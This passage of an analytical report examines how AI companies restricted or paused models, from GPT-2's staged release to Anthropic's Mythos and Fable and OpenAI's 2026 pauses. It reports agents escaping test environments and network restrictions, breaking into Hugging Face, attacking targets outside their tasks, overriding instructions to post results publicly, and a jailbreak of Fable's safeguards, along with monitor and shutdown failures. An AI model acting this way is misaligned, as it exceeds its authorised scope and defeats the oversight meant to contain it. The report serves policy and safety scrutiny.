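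Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, defended the decision as practice for more serious cases. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), he said the field would need "a huge amount of historical examples" of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release did little good for a model so easily copied but might set a useful precedent. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, which had adopted a staged release for Grover, praised the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

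Giving journalists early access shows that OpenAI wanted coverage, but a laboratory hoping to start a public debate would need coverage too. OpenAI's actions after the coverage died down are more informative. It negotiated research agreements with four outside institutions, published its detector and a long report, and released every version it had withheld. A company interested only in publicity could have skipped most of this. But OpenAI was not selling GPT-2, so it lost no sales by waiting, and we can't tell from this case how it would behave when caution meant losing money.

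### Why a quiet outcome settles so little

The harm predicted from GPT-2 did not occur. The warning may have been wrong, but there are at least three other possible explanations, and the GPT-2 record supports each to a different degree.

After November 2019, anyone could download the full model, train it on whatever text they liked and run it without OpenAI's knowledge, so if misuse stayed rare after that, withholding the model cannot be the reason. The delay may still have discouraged some low-skilled people while they were curious, and OpenAI's warnings may have made readers and websites more alert.

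The misuse may also have gone unseen. How likely that is depends on how much misuse the monitoring would have caught. Suppose there is initially an even chance that a spam campaign is using GPT-2. If the monitors would catch such a campaign nine times in ten, finding nothing should lower that chance to about 9%. If they would catch it only one time in ten, the chance falls just to 47%. Nobody knows the real rate. OpenAI's staff were mostly reading public forums, where a state agency or a careful criminal would not discuss plans, and the text itself was difficult to recognise. Finding no misuse is weaker evidence for models that write better, because their output is harder to notice.

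The third explanation, which fits the record best, is that GPT-2 was too weak to be worth misusing. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that it was still difficult to get a model to produce convincing template messages consistently without much human supervision. A spammer who has to check the output and discard half of it may save little by using a machine. OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as text generators became more reliable. If that is right, GPT-2's quiet first year is weak evidence about the stronger models that came later, which were part of OpenAI's concern from the beginning.

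Whether OpenAI was right to wait depends on what it knew in February 2019 and how waiting affected other people, so a harmless outcome does not show that the decision was wrong. During the delay, outside researchers could not fully verify its results. Vanya Cohen, one of the two Brown students, argued that withholding the model delayed work on countermeasures more than it delayed copying, because such a model was the best available tool for detecting its own text.

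OpenAI's later tests partly contradict Cohen. A detector built on RoBERTa, a different model that was already public, did better than one built on a GPT-2 of similar capacity. OpenAI had also published text samples from all four versions in May, so researchers could train detectors on the largest model's writing without having the model. But they could not use those samples to study further training of the full model for a particular purpose, the kind of misuse that most often defeated detectors. Withholding the full model seems to have deprived ordinary users of little, since developers were already using the smaller versions to complete code and correct grammar.

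### What a fair test would need

The February announcement was almost impossible to prove wrong, because OpenAI described what it could imagine people doing without estimating how likely any of it was, or by when. A company that wants its warning to be checkable should name a harm, the people likely to cause it, a rough probability and a date. For example, "More than one spam campaign in a hundred will use this model within a year of release" would be much easier to disprove than "People could use this model for spam."

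Investigators would then need to measure how well their monitoring works. They could plant machine-written posts on cooperating websites and count how many the monitors catch, which would supply the detection rate missing from the GPT-2 case. Because spam and fake reviews were common long before GPT-2, they would also need to compare the increase after a release with any increase in places or languages where the model was little use. GPT-2 was trained mostly on English text, so other languages might have served as a rough control group. The comparison would have had to start with the release of the Brown copy, because a later start would have included some of that equivalent model's effects in the baseline.

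OpenAI chose its four research partners itself. Its standard agreement required partners to send it any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher and to get its written approval to publish. OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds, but it decided what counted as a safety ground. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes independent audits during a staged release and a neutral board to choose who gets early access, partly so that auditors need not fear losing access if they publish something unflattering. Such a board could also have decided in advance which findings would halt the next release. In August 2019 OpenAI said only that misuse of the 774-million-parameter model or a partner's results might change its plans.

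## Models offered only to selected customers: company claims against outside tests

Anthropic's warning about Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, was easier to check than OpenAI's warning about GPT-2. Anthropic kept the model from the public because of its ability to find and exploit software flaws, which outsiders could measure. By June they had good evidence that Mythos Preview was far better than earlier models at turning a known flaw into a working attack, but much less evidence that it was far better at finding flaws. No test of ability could show whether Anthropic also had other reasons for holding the model back.

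### What Anthropic claimed, and who got the model

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) claimed that AI models could now outdo "all but the most skilled humans" at finding software flaws. It said Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it.

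Eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, got the model first, along with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They were to look for and repair flaws in their own systems. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use, after which it would charge $25 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $125 per million of output.

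Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview to everyone, but it hoped to sell models of the same class widely once it had safeguards that could block the most dangerous answers. It began doing so on 9 June, when it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to trusted partners. The two are the same underlying model, but Fable has much stricter safeguards. On the day of the April announcement, when nearly all the public evidence was Anthropic's own, the developer Simon Willison (2026) accepted the case for the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

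### What the outside tests found

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested models' hacking ability since 2023. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a test on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A model has to complete 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over entirely, which AISI estimates would take people about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps, and did so in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

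AISI then received a newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the results for that version and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The table also includes Cooling Tower, a second simulation, of an industrial network.

| Model | Full runs of The Last Ones | Full runs of Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | none |
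| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | none |

Ten attempts is a small sample. If the newer Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equally good at The Last Ones, Mythos would still get at least six of their nine combined successes about 18% of the time by chance. The Cooling Tower results also favor Mythos, so the gap is probably real, but there are too few runs to measure its size.

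Both simulations were easier than many real targets. Nobody was defending the networks, a model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and AISI had already given it access and told it to attack. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it was inside, but would not say whether it could attack well-defended ones. However, the model was still improving when it reached AISI's cap of 100 million tokens per attempt, so an attacker with a larger budget might do better.

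*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, combines about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model can exploit security flaws. It puts the version of Mythos Preview that partners received about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from four sets of tests, one of them Anthropic's own, so the estimate is not fully independent of the company.

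Epoch AI also explains why some people had seen no difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Some early comparisons used a weaker version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5. In others, both models scored near the maximum, which hid any gap. AISI had the same problem with its shorter hacking tasks, because both models completed nearly all of the longest tasks in that set.

Anthropic's claim about finding flaws is harder to confirm. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations and found that they exceeded the 2025 level by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Anthropic had just paid for a huge amount of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them.

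There is some evidence that other AI tools could match Anthropic's Mythos Preview at finding software flaws. AISLE, a startup, claims that even some small, freely available models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. The strength of this evidence depends on how much help the models had, because recognising a flaw in a short piece of code is easier than finding it somewhere in an operating system. Tests on curl, a heavily audited code library, provide stronger evidence. Its maintainers had reportedly already run several AI scanners on it, and Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it was more advanced at finding problems than the earlier tools.

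R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* reports a complaint from Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, that Anthropic had published no false-alarm rate and no comparison with conventional code-checking tools. User reports collected by Epoch AI give only partial evidence on false alarms. Cloudflare and the curl maintainers both thought there were few, although at curl they outnumbered the real finding four to one. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage at this stage lay mostly in raising fewer false alarms and better identifying which flaws mattered. That could still save defenders a great deal of work.

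Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies' claims, judged Mythos "not actually far off trend". He has a case on general ability. *Claude Mythos #3*, by thezvi, describes an analysis in which Ramez Naam compared Anthropic's scores with those of other companies' models and concluded that Mythos broke only Anthropic's own trend. Earlier Claude models had been well behind OpenAI's, and Mythos was narrowly ahead. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt disputes that the analysis is meaningful, and thezvi thinks each Claude model should be compared with the previous one. But Anthropic restricted Mythos because of its hacking ability, and Epoch AI's figures on exploiting flaws contradict Marcus.

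### Danger, or too few chips?

According to R&D World, a shortage of computing power probably contributed to the restriction. Three days before the announcement, Anthropic had stopped subscribers from using their Claude plans with outside agent software, and a manager explained that "capacity is a resource we manage thoughtfully". The Claude website had been down for about 27 hours over the previous 90 days (98.73% uptime). In May, the French site Clubic reported Amodei as saying that revenue and usage had grown at an annualised rate of about 80-fold in the first quarter, when the company had planned capacity for tenfold annual growth. Mythos is also larger than Opus, and larger models generally cost more to run.

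Anthropic's shortage of computing power explains why it wanted few customers better than it explains which ones it chose. If it had only wanted to ration its chips, it could have set a high price and sold to anyone willing to pay. Instead, it gave organisations that maintain widely used software free capacity worth up to $100 million, enough at its own prices for the model to write 800 billion tokens.

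However, Anthropic kept rationing access after the safeguards were ready. When Fable 5 came back on sale in July after a suspension, subscribers on most plans could spend up to half of their weekly allowance on it for one week, and further use required separate credits. The simplest explanation is the cost of running the model. Safety and capacity probably both contributed to the April decision, and Anthropic's internal demand forecasts from that month would show how much each contributed.

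In October, Amodei responded to Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate who had accused Anthropic of racing to build superintelligence while talking about caution. Amodei listed things the company had given up for safety, and *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports his claim that Anthropic had held Mythos back for four months. A Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), adds that Anthropic had trained a Mythos-class model by February but did not offer one to the public until June, and that it probably lost a good part of a several-month lead by waiting.

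The public can confirm the June date, but the only source for the February date is Anthropic itself. Some of those four months would have passed anyway, because a company has to test and adjust a new model before selling it. According to Epoch AI, the version that partners received in April was much stronger than an earlier internal one, so Anthropic seems to have been improving the model as well as waiting. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that the company doubled the staff working on the hacking safeguards in the month before the June launch. If unfinished safeguards had been the only obstacle since February, the company would probably have added those people sooner.

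The size of the lead is also uncertain. Epoch AI's central estimates for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are about four months apart, but the intervals overlap and the index covers only hacking. Naam's comparison suggests a narrower lead in general ability, which most customers care about more than hacking. Anthropic held the model back and probably lost sales as a result, but the loss attributable to safety was probably less than four months' worth of sales.

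### "Cannot rule out" and "Critical"

OpenAI has assigned cybersecurity levels both on the basis of test results and as a precaution. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming, and announced in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* that it was treating the model as High as a precaution. This meant it applied the High safeguards without waiting for test results showing that the model had that level of ability.

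Applying the High safeguards as a precaution can be sensible, but it is weak evidence that a model is dangerous. Suppose a company applies them to every model that has at least a one-in-ten chance of deserving them. The label would be wrong nine times in ten for models at the bottom of that range, and the company might still be right to use it. A precautionary claim would also be much harder for outsiders to refute than a claim that a model had passed a test. They could repeat the test, but to show that a precaution was unnecessary they would have to prove that the model lacked the ability.

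OpenAI wrote on 7 August 2026 that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra, and confirmed that level on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. Two days later it began releasing the model, first to a limited set of organisations and over the following days to paying ChatGPT users and business customers.

The public version of Astra refuses advanced hacking requests, The Free Press Journal reported at the launch. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full abilities. Within four weeks of the first warning, OpenAI had restricted one part of what Astra could do and was selling the rest, whereas Anthropic had kept all of Mythos Preview off the market. OpenAI's approach gives up much less revenue, but the blocked abilities are still in the model that the public uses, so preventing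 their use depends on how well the safeguards work.

AISI tested Astra before its release, with OpenAI's misuse classifiers for hacking switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, attacking its targets through software they relied on. Nobody had asked it to do this, and the targets were outside its assigned task. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did the same in 6.3% of runs. The attacks were simulated, so no real system was harmed.

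These figures support OpenAI's claim that Astra is unusually capable, since a model that completes such an attack unprompted could presumably do it at least as often on request. They do not measure the risk to customers using the public version, which has the classifiers switched on. OpenAI restricted Astra's hacking abilities so that customers could not misuse them, but in AISI's test the model went beyond its instructions without any malicious customer. Limiting access does not remove that danger, because the same thing could happen to a trusted tester with the full version. Reuters reported that GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor that OpenAI halted in September, had also not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

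Google also restricted access at first when it announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, according to Business Today and 9to5Google. A limited release is weak evidence of danger, because companies also start with a few customers to find faults. Mythos Preview and Astra are better cases for checking company claims, because each company named a dangerous ability and AISI tested the model for it. To judge Argon the same way, outsiders would need a comparable claim from Google and a test of the model before its safeguards are added.

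### A suspension that Anthropic did not choose

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 on 12 June, three days after it went on sale, to comply with a US government order. The order required the company to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) identifies the agency as the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

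The government acted because researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way round some of Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it on 11 June, according to Fortune (2026), and said he was also worried about other companies' models. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called officials. PBS reported that President Trump shared the concern before his team imposed the controls.

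The government and Anthropic give different accounts of the hours before the order. An official told Axios that the government had spent a long time that Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got 90 minutes' notice and no details of the threat. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* reports that David Sacks, who by then co-chaired the president's council of science advisers, claimed Amodei had refused to fix the flaw or pull the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) calls the bypass narrow and the order a misunderstanding.

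The available evidence on how serious the bypass was favors Anthropic, though most of it comes from the company itself. Anthropic says it later tested whether a range of models could produce the one attack demonstration in Amazon's report, and that all of them could, including its own small model Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's invitation. She told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with its contents, because the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask.

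In April Anthropic described Mythos's hacking ability as exceptional, and in June it argued that what Amazon got out of Fable was ordinary. Both claims can be true if the bypass reached only the model's ordinary abilities. But the April warning may have made the June argument less convincing. An official told Axios that the administration did not see other companies' models as threats to national security, because none passed the threshold set by Mythos.

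On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts their number at more than 100. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by the company's own count, blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

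### Who gains and who loses

Defenders on the list gain the most from restricted access. Palo Alto Networks, a security company and one of the partners, claimed that Mythos Preview and similar models did a year's worth of its security testing in under three weeks. The public also benefits when partners fix widely used software, provided people install the updates. Defenders not on the list have to wait for those fixes and cannot search their own systems with the same tool. Under the June order, Anthropic's foreign partners waited longer than its American ones. In October 2026 Anthropic widened its scheme so that security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access, but the company still decides who qualifies.

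Safeguards inconvenience ordinary users. Anthropic deliberately set Fable's classifiers to refuse many requests that were probably harmless, more than for any earlier model, and admitted that users found this frustrating. It also began keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse. Users may well be safer as a result, but they can't see when an attack has been prevented, while they do notice the refusals.

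Offering a model only to selected customers gives rivals time to sell their own. While Mythos Preview was closed to the public, OpenAI was selling GPT-5.5, which did as well on The Last Ones as the first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested. Google and Microsoft, which also build AI models, benefited as partners because they could use Anthropic's strongest model two months before the public could buy one like it.

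A company that offers a model only to selected customers gives up revenue while the restriction lasts, but it also benefits. Anthropic got publicity for Mythos's strength, close work with some of the world's largest companies, and partners who would have to start paying when their credits ran out. Its real loss was the customers who would have bought Mythos in the spring but went to a competitor or did without. Anthropic's sales staff could estimate how many there were, and an auditor with access to their records could check the estimate.

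## OpenAI's pauses of 2026 and the reasons it gave

OpenAI limited who could use Astra's hacking abilities, but much of the precaution it took in 2026 applied to work that customers never saw. By the end of September it had stopped or held back work on its models at least seven times. Almost everything in the table comes from OpenAI itself. The main exception is the last row, on GPT-6.1 Astra, which the Wall Street Journal reported first.

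| Stop | What stopped | What continued | Stated reason | Condition for resuming | Resumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon model, disclosed 20 July | Staff use of the model | Not stated | Unwanted actions that earlier tests had missed | None announced beforehand | Several weeks before 20 July, with limited access |
| Tool use in research, July | Runs in which the strongest models could execute code or reach the internet | Runs without such tools | The break-in at Hugging Face | A judgement, job by job, that the work was safe | Gradually |
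| Astra, 7 August | Internal work that did not meet new security controls | Work that met them | OpenAI could not rule out Critical hacking ability | Meeting the controls | Gradually; a good deal was still on hold on 18 August |
| Reinforcement learning, announced 18 August | Two weeks of this training on the latest models meant for release | Other training | Time to secure and monitor research systems better | None announced beforehand | By 18 August |
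| Largest planned run, announced 18 August | One very large reinforcement learning run | Smaller training runs and tests | Need for more evidence of safe behaviour | New safety and security requirements in place | 28 August |
| Most capable models, announced by 25 September | Training, testing and use with tools | Work on less capable models | An agent in training had gained limited internet access | Confirmation that the gap was closed, and more attack tests | 1 October |
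| GPT-6.1 Astra, reported 28 September | Public release planned for October | Research use of the base model; launch of GPT-6.1 Sol | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | Not given | Not given |

OpenAI's stated reasons for the pauses are mostly credible. But the pauses were narrower than many headlines suggested, and the defences that OpenAI strengthened in August failed about a month later.

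### The long-horizon model

The first pause involved a model OpenAI designed to work alone for very long periods. In May the company had announced that this model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. Staff who used it found that it kept trying where earlier models had given up. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an example from a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Staff had told the model to post its results only on the company's internal chat, but the contest's instructions called for public posting. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and then posted the results publicly.

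Outsiders can confirm part of this account. OpenAI quickly withdrew the posting, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

OpenAI cut off staff access and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions better during long sessions and added a monitor that reviews a whole session instead of one action at a time. To check the new safeguards, it replayed a small set of sessions in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity. An outside assessor might have rated one of them as more severe, a command that would have ended every process the model had permission to stop on its machine if it had not timed out.

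OpenAI presented the episode as a success for iterative deployment, its name for releasing systems, finding problems in use and then improving the safeguards. In its post of 20 July, it wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since restoring access. According to its later technical report, OpenAI found that same day that its own agents had probably broken into Hugging Face. The claim in the post can still be true, because the post was about staff use and the break-in happened during a test. But anyone who read the post as a description of OpenAI's safety in general would have got far too favourable a picture.

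### The break-in at Hugging Face and the August stops

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could attack software. The agents broke out of the test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face and four other services, which are unnamed in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). METR later found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. In late September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was still calling it the company's most severe event.

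OpenAI said it had put its monitoring in the wrong places. It had concentrated on staff use of its strongest models and on its main reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest, and did not monitor every test in which a model had tools. OpenAI added in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident, judging by tests it ran afterwards. If that is right, OpenAI already had the technology it needed but had not applied it to its own research. The claim is more believable because it embarrasses OpenAI, but it also reassures customers and relies on OpenAI's own tests.

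The company first stopped research runs in which its strongest models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided job by job what else could restart. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning also followed the break-in, and gave staff time to attack their own research systems to find weaknesses. OpenAI wrote that meeting the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure for either.

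Altman gave a broader reason, writing that OpenAI had always promised to act if it felt that its models' abilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) took this as a sign that Astra was showing misalignment. But a company can fall behind on safety work before a model misbehaves, so Altman's sentence does not necessarily mean that. Two weeks later, OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. Anthropic had taken a different line from Altman a few days before his post, saying that its most capable models would not require a pause if developers followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report.

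### How much actually stopped

The stop on 7 August shows how a limited pause can later be described as a broader one. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it was pausing internal activities involving Astra "that do not yet meet these strengthened security control requirements". An AI-generated summary in OECD's *OpenAI Pauses Astra AI Model Over Autonomous Cyberattack Risks* (2026) described this as a pause in Astra's development, with no further work until stricter controls were in place. But work that already met the requirements could continue. OpenAI released the model less than four weeks later, which would have been difficult if development had stopped.

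Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official who said OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plans to delay the release, which is some outside support for a delay. But Axios noted that the timing of the release had been unclear, so outsiders could not work out how long the delay was.

Coverage of the reinforcement learning pause had the same problem on a smaller scale. Forlini's headline refers to AI training in general, but her first sentence limits the pause to "some aspects" of it. OpenAI's wording was narrower still, covering one stage of training, and only for the latest models the company meant to release.

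OpenAI described its largest run less carefully. In August it said its largest "planned" run remained on hold. On 1 September it said it had "restarted" the run, which it had "previously paused". These statements leave unclear whether OpenAI delayed a run that had never begun or interrupted its biggest project of this kind. OpenAI's records of computer use would show whether the run had begun.

The long-horizon pause and the two-week training pause were harder to check because OpenAI disclosed them only after they had ended, when outsiders could no longer observe them. OpenAI handled Astra better, announcing the stop the day after it concluded that it could not rule out Critical ability.

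### What set off the September pause

On Friday 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had exceeded their instructions on US government websites. Hours later it announced a pause. The Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), links the pause to the incidents in its headline, though the text mostly gives the order of events.

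The government incidents were apparently minor. In one, agents found developer keys that gave access to government data, and in another, they reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere online. Neither seems to have exposed private data. Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, separately reported that agents apparently belonging to OpenAI had tried and failed to hack an Education Department website. OpenAI had not confirmed this.

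OpenAI's incident report gives a different trigger for the pause. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes it at length. On 20 September, an agent in training was supposed to answer a question about the writer of a blog post, using only a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and "subsequently" decided to pause the rest.

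OpenAI's version is better supported. Its conditions for resuming were to confirm that it had closed the network gap and to run more attack tests. Both make sense as responses to an escape during training, but they would do little about agents that misuse government websites they are allowed to visit. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also treats the government incidents as separate.

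The timing still leaves room for doubt. OpenAI called the escape "a lot less severe" than some earlier incidents, yet responded with a broader stop than the two-week pause that followed the Hugging Face incident. It explained that this was the first such incident since it had strengthened its security. That is a good reason to stop, but it applied equally on 20 September and 25 September. If the Associated Press is right that OpenAI decided on the wider pause only hours after disclosing the government incidents, the bad publicity may have hastened the decision. Dated messages from that week would settle the question.

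The length of the pause also depends on when it began. OpenAI counted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Counting back from 1 October gives a start date of 20 September, when OpenAI had stopped only the affected run. If the wider pause began on 25 September, it lasted about six days.

Press coverage described the scope of this pause more accurately than before. OpenAI said it was pausing "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Inference means running a trained model. The wording is ambiguous because "with tool-use" could limit the whole list or only the last item. When OpenAI later announced what it had restarted, it named reinforcement learning and internal inference, so pretraining may have continued throughout. If so, the Associated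 Press phrase "halt development" was too strong.

### Whether the fixes worked

The defences that OpenAI described in August included network controls meant to ensure that a single weakness would not be enough for a model to reach the internet. They did not prevent the September escape, which came 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run.

Detection worked better. In August OpenAI had set a target of raising an alert within 30 minutes. TechSpot reports that the September alert came within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and staff took another two and a half hours to stop the run by hand. OpenAI admitted there had been confusion about whether to stop it. Under its August rules, staff who receive an alert of the highest priority should pause the work unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If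 this alert had that priority, OpenAI missed the deadline by about two hours.

OpenAI did not resume training the model involved, and instead planned a new run with improved alignment. Before restarting other work, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents escaped their restrictions, moved between systems and reached the live internet. Some of these weaknesses were presumably present when OpenAI restarted training in August, so it had resumed too early by the standard it adopted in October.

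There is independent evidence that OpenAI spent the pause on security. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the tests uncovered a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Brotli's developers had corrected the code in February without realising that the flaw was a security problem, and had not released a new version. After OpenAI told them, they released updates and published a record of the flaw. OpenAI would have been unlikely to find the flaw if it had only been pretending to test its defences.

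OpenAI concluded only that it had not found a route to the internet that its agents "could trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". This does not rule out routes that take effort to exploit, or routes that the monitors can detect but staff are slow to close, as happened in September. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems the day before. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

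OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and announced this on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. For 22 days, anyone relying on OpenAI's public statements would have thought the pause was still in force, and the company could be seen as showing restraint when it had already resumed training. A detailed security post takes time to prepare, but OpenAI could have said in one sentence that training had resumed without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

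### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, during the pause, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters emphasised the internal tests in which the model had acted outside its authorised scope, while KTVU emphasised the researchers who had raised concerns. The two accounts are compatible, since researchers run the tests, but the Reuters account suggests that a bad test result blocks a release, while KTVU's suggests that blocking one takes employees who are willing to object and executives who are willing to listen.

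The result is surprising given what OpenAI had written four weeks earlier about the previous version. For *Path to Astra*, OpenAI had built a trap from the hardest tasks in the evaluation behind the Hugging Face incident. A model could either solve its assigned task or try to break into the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break in during 56% of the tests, and Astra never did.

AISI's simulated attacks reversed the ranking of the same two models, with Astra far more likely than Sol to attack targets outside its task. Protections against hacking do not obviously explain the difference, since both organisations had switched them off. More likely, whether a model stays within limits depends heavily on the situation. OpenAI had trained Astra with special attention to such limits and built its test from an incident it already understood. AISI's test may have been less familiar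 to Astra.

AISI's figures make OpenAI's reason for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra more credible, because they show the same kind of behaviour in the model's predecessor. The reason also reflects badly on OpenAI's product, and a company inventing an excuse would probably have chosen a more flattering one. The wider pause may have contributed too, because it covered testing of the most capable models and OpenAI lost some of the time it needed before an October launch. But a lack of time would normally explain a delay better than a decision to shelve the release.

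OpenAI shelved the release but kept the base model for research. It launched another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, at about the same time, which reduced the cost of the decision because OpenAI still had something new to sell. The research use matters more for safety, because the July break-in and the September escape both began inside OpenAI. The safety of that research depended on the same containment that the company was repairing that week.

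### What OpenAI says should govern a stop

OpenAI said in September that it expected to "hit pause" again as AI develops. One reason for the Astra stop on 7 August came from its Preparedness Framework, but the September stop had a different basis. OpenAI wrote in its incident report that its safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption turned out to be false, so OpenAI stopped.

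This rule is promising because staff can apply it without deciding how dangerous a model is. They only have to notice that an assumption has failed. Outsiders could check too if a company published its assumptions before training began. But such an argument can omit important steps. In the September case, monitoring detected the escape, as OpenAI had assumed, but detection is of limited use if the shutdown then fails. The rule for restarting is weaker, because OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and outsiders cannot test a company's confidence.

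In *Pacing our model development*, a policy newsletter, OpenAI also asked California to amend SB 53 to require companies to monitor their most advanced models for serious incidents during training and testing. The rule would have applied to the kind of test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. It would also make rivals pay for monitoring, as OpenAI already does. That commercial advantage is not a reason to oppose the rule, which would make it harder for any company to save money by not monitoring its tests.

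On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, went further and proposed capability limits that AI developers would share. A shared limit would ease the fear, written into both OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks, that a careful company will fall behind a less careful one. It would also require common tests and someone able to inspect models before release, when the companies know far more about them than anyone else does. It would address only part of OpenAI's problems in 2026, because it would not have closed the gap in the company's own network that let the agent out in September.

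## Anthropic's delayed training run, as told to investors and to the public

Anthropic first disclosed the delay to investors on 26 October 2026, in the risk section of its prospectus. Amodei then told the public in his essay of 30 November, where he presented the delay as a higher standard of safety. The two accounts agree on what was delayed and roughly for how long, but they stress different reasons and drawbacks. Anthropic probably did delay something. The delay is likely to hurt the company less than Amodei's comparison with its rivals implies, and to do even less to slow the arrival of dangerous AI.

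### Amodei's two essays on pacing

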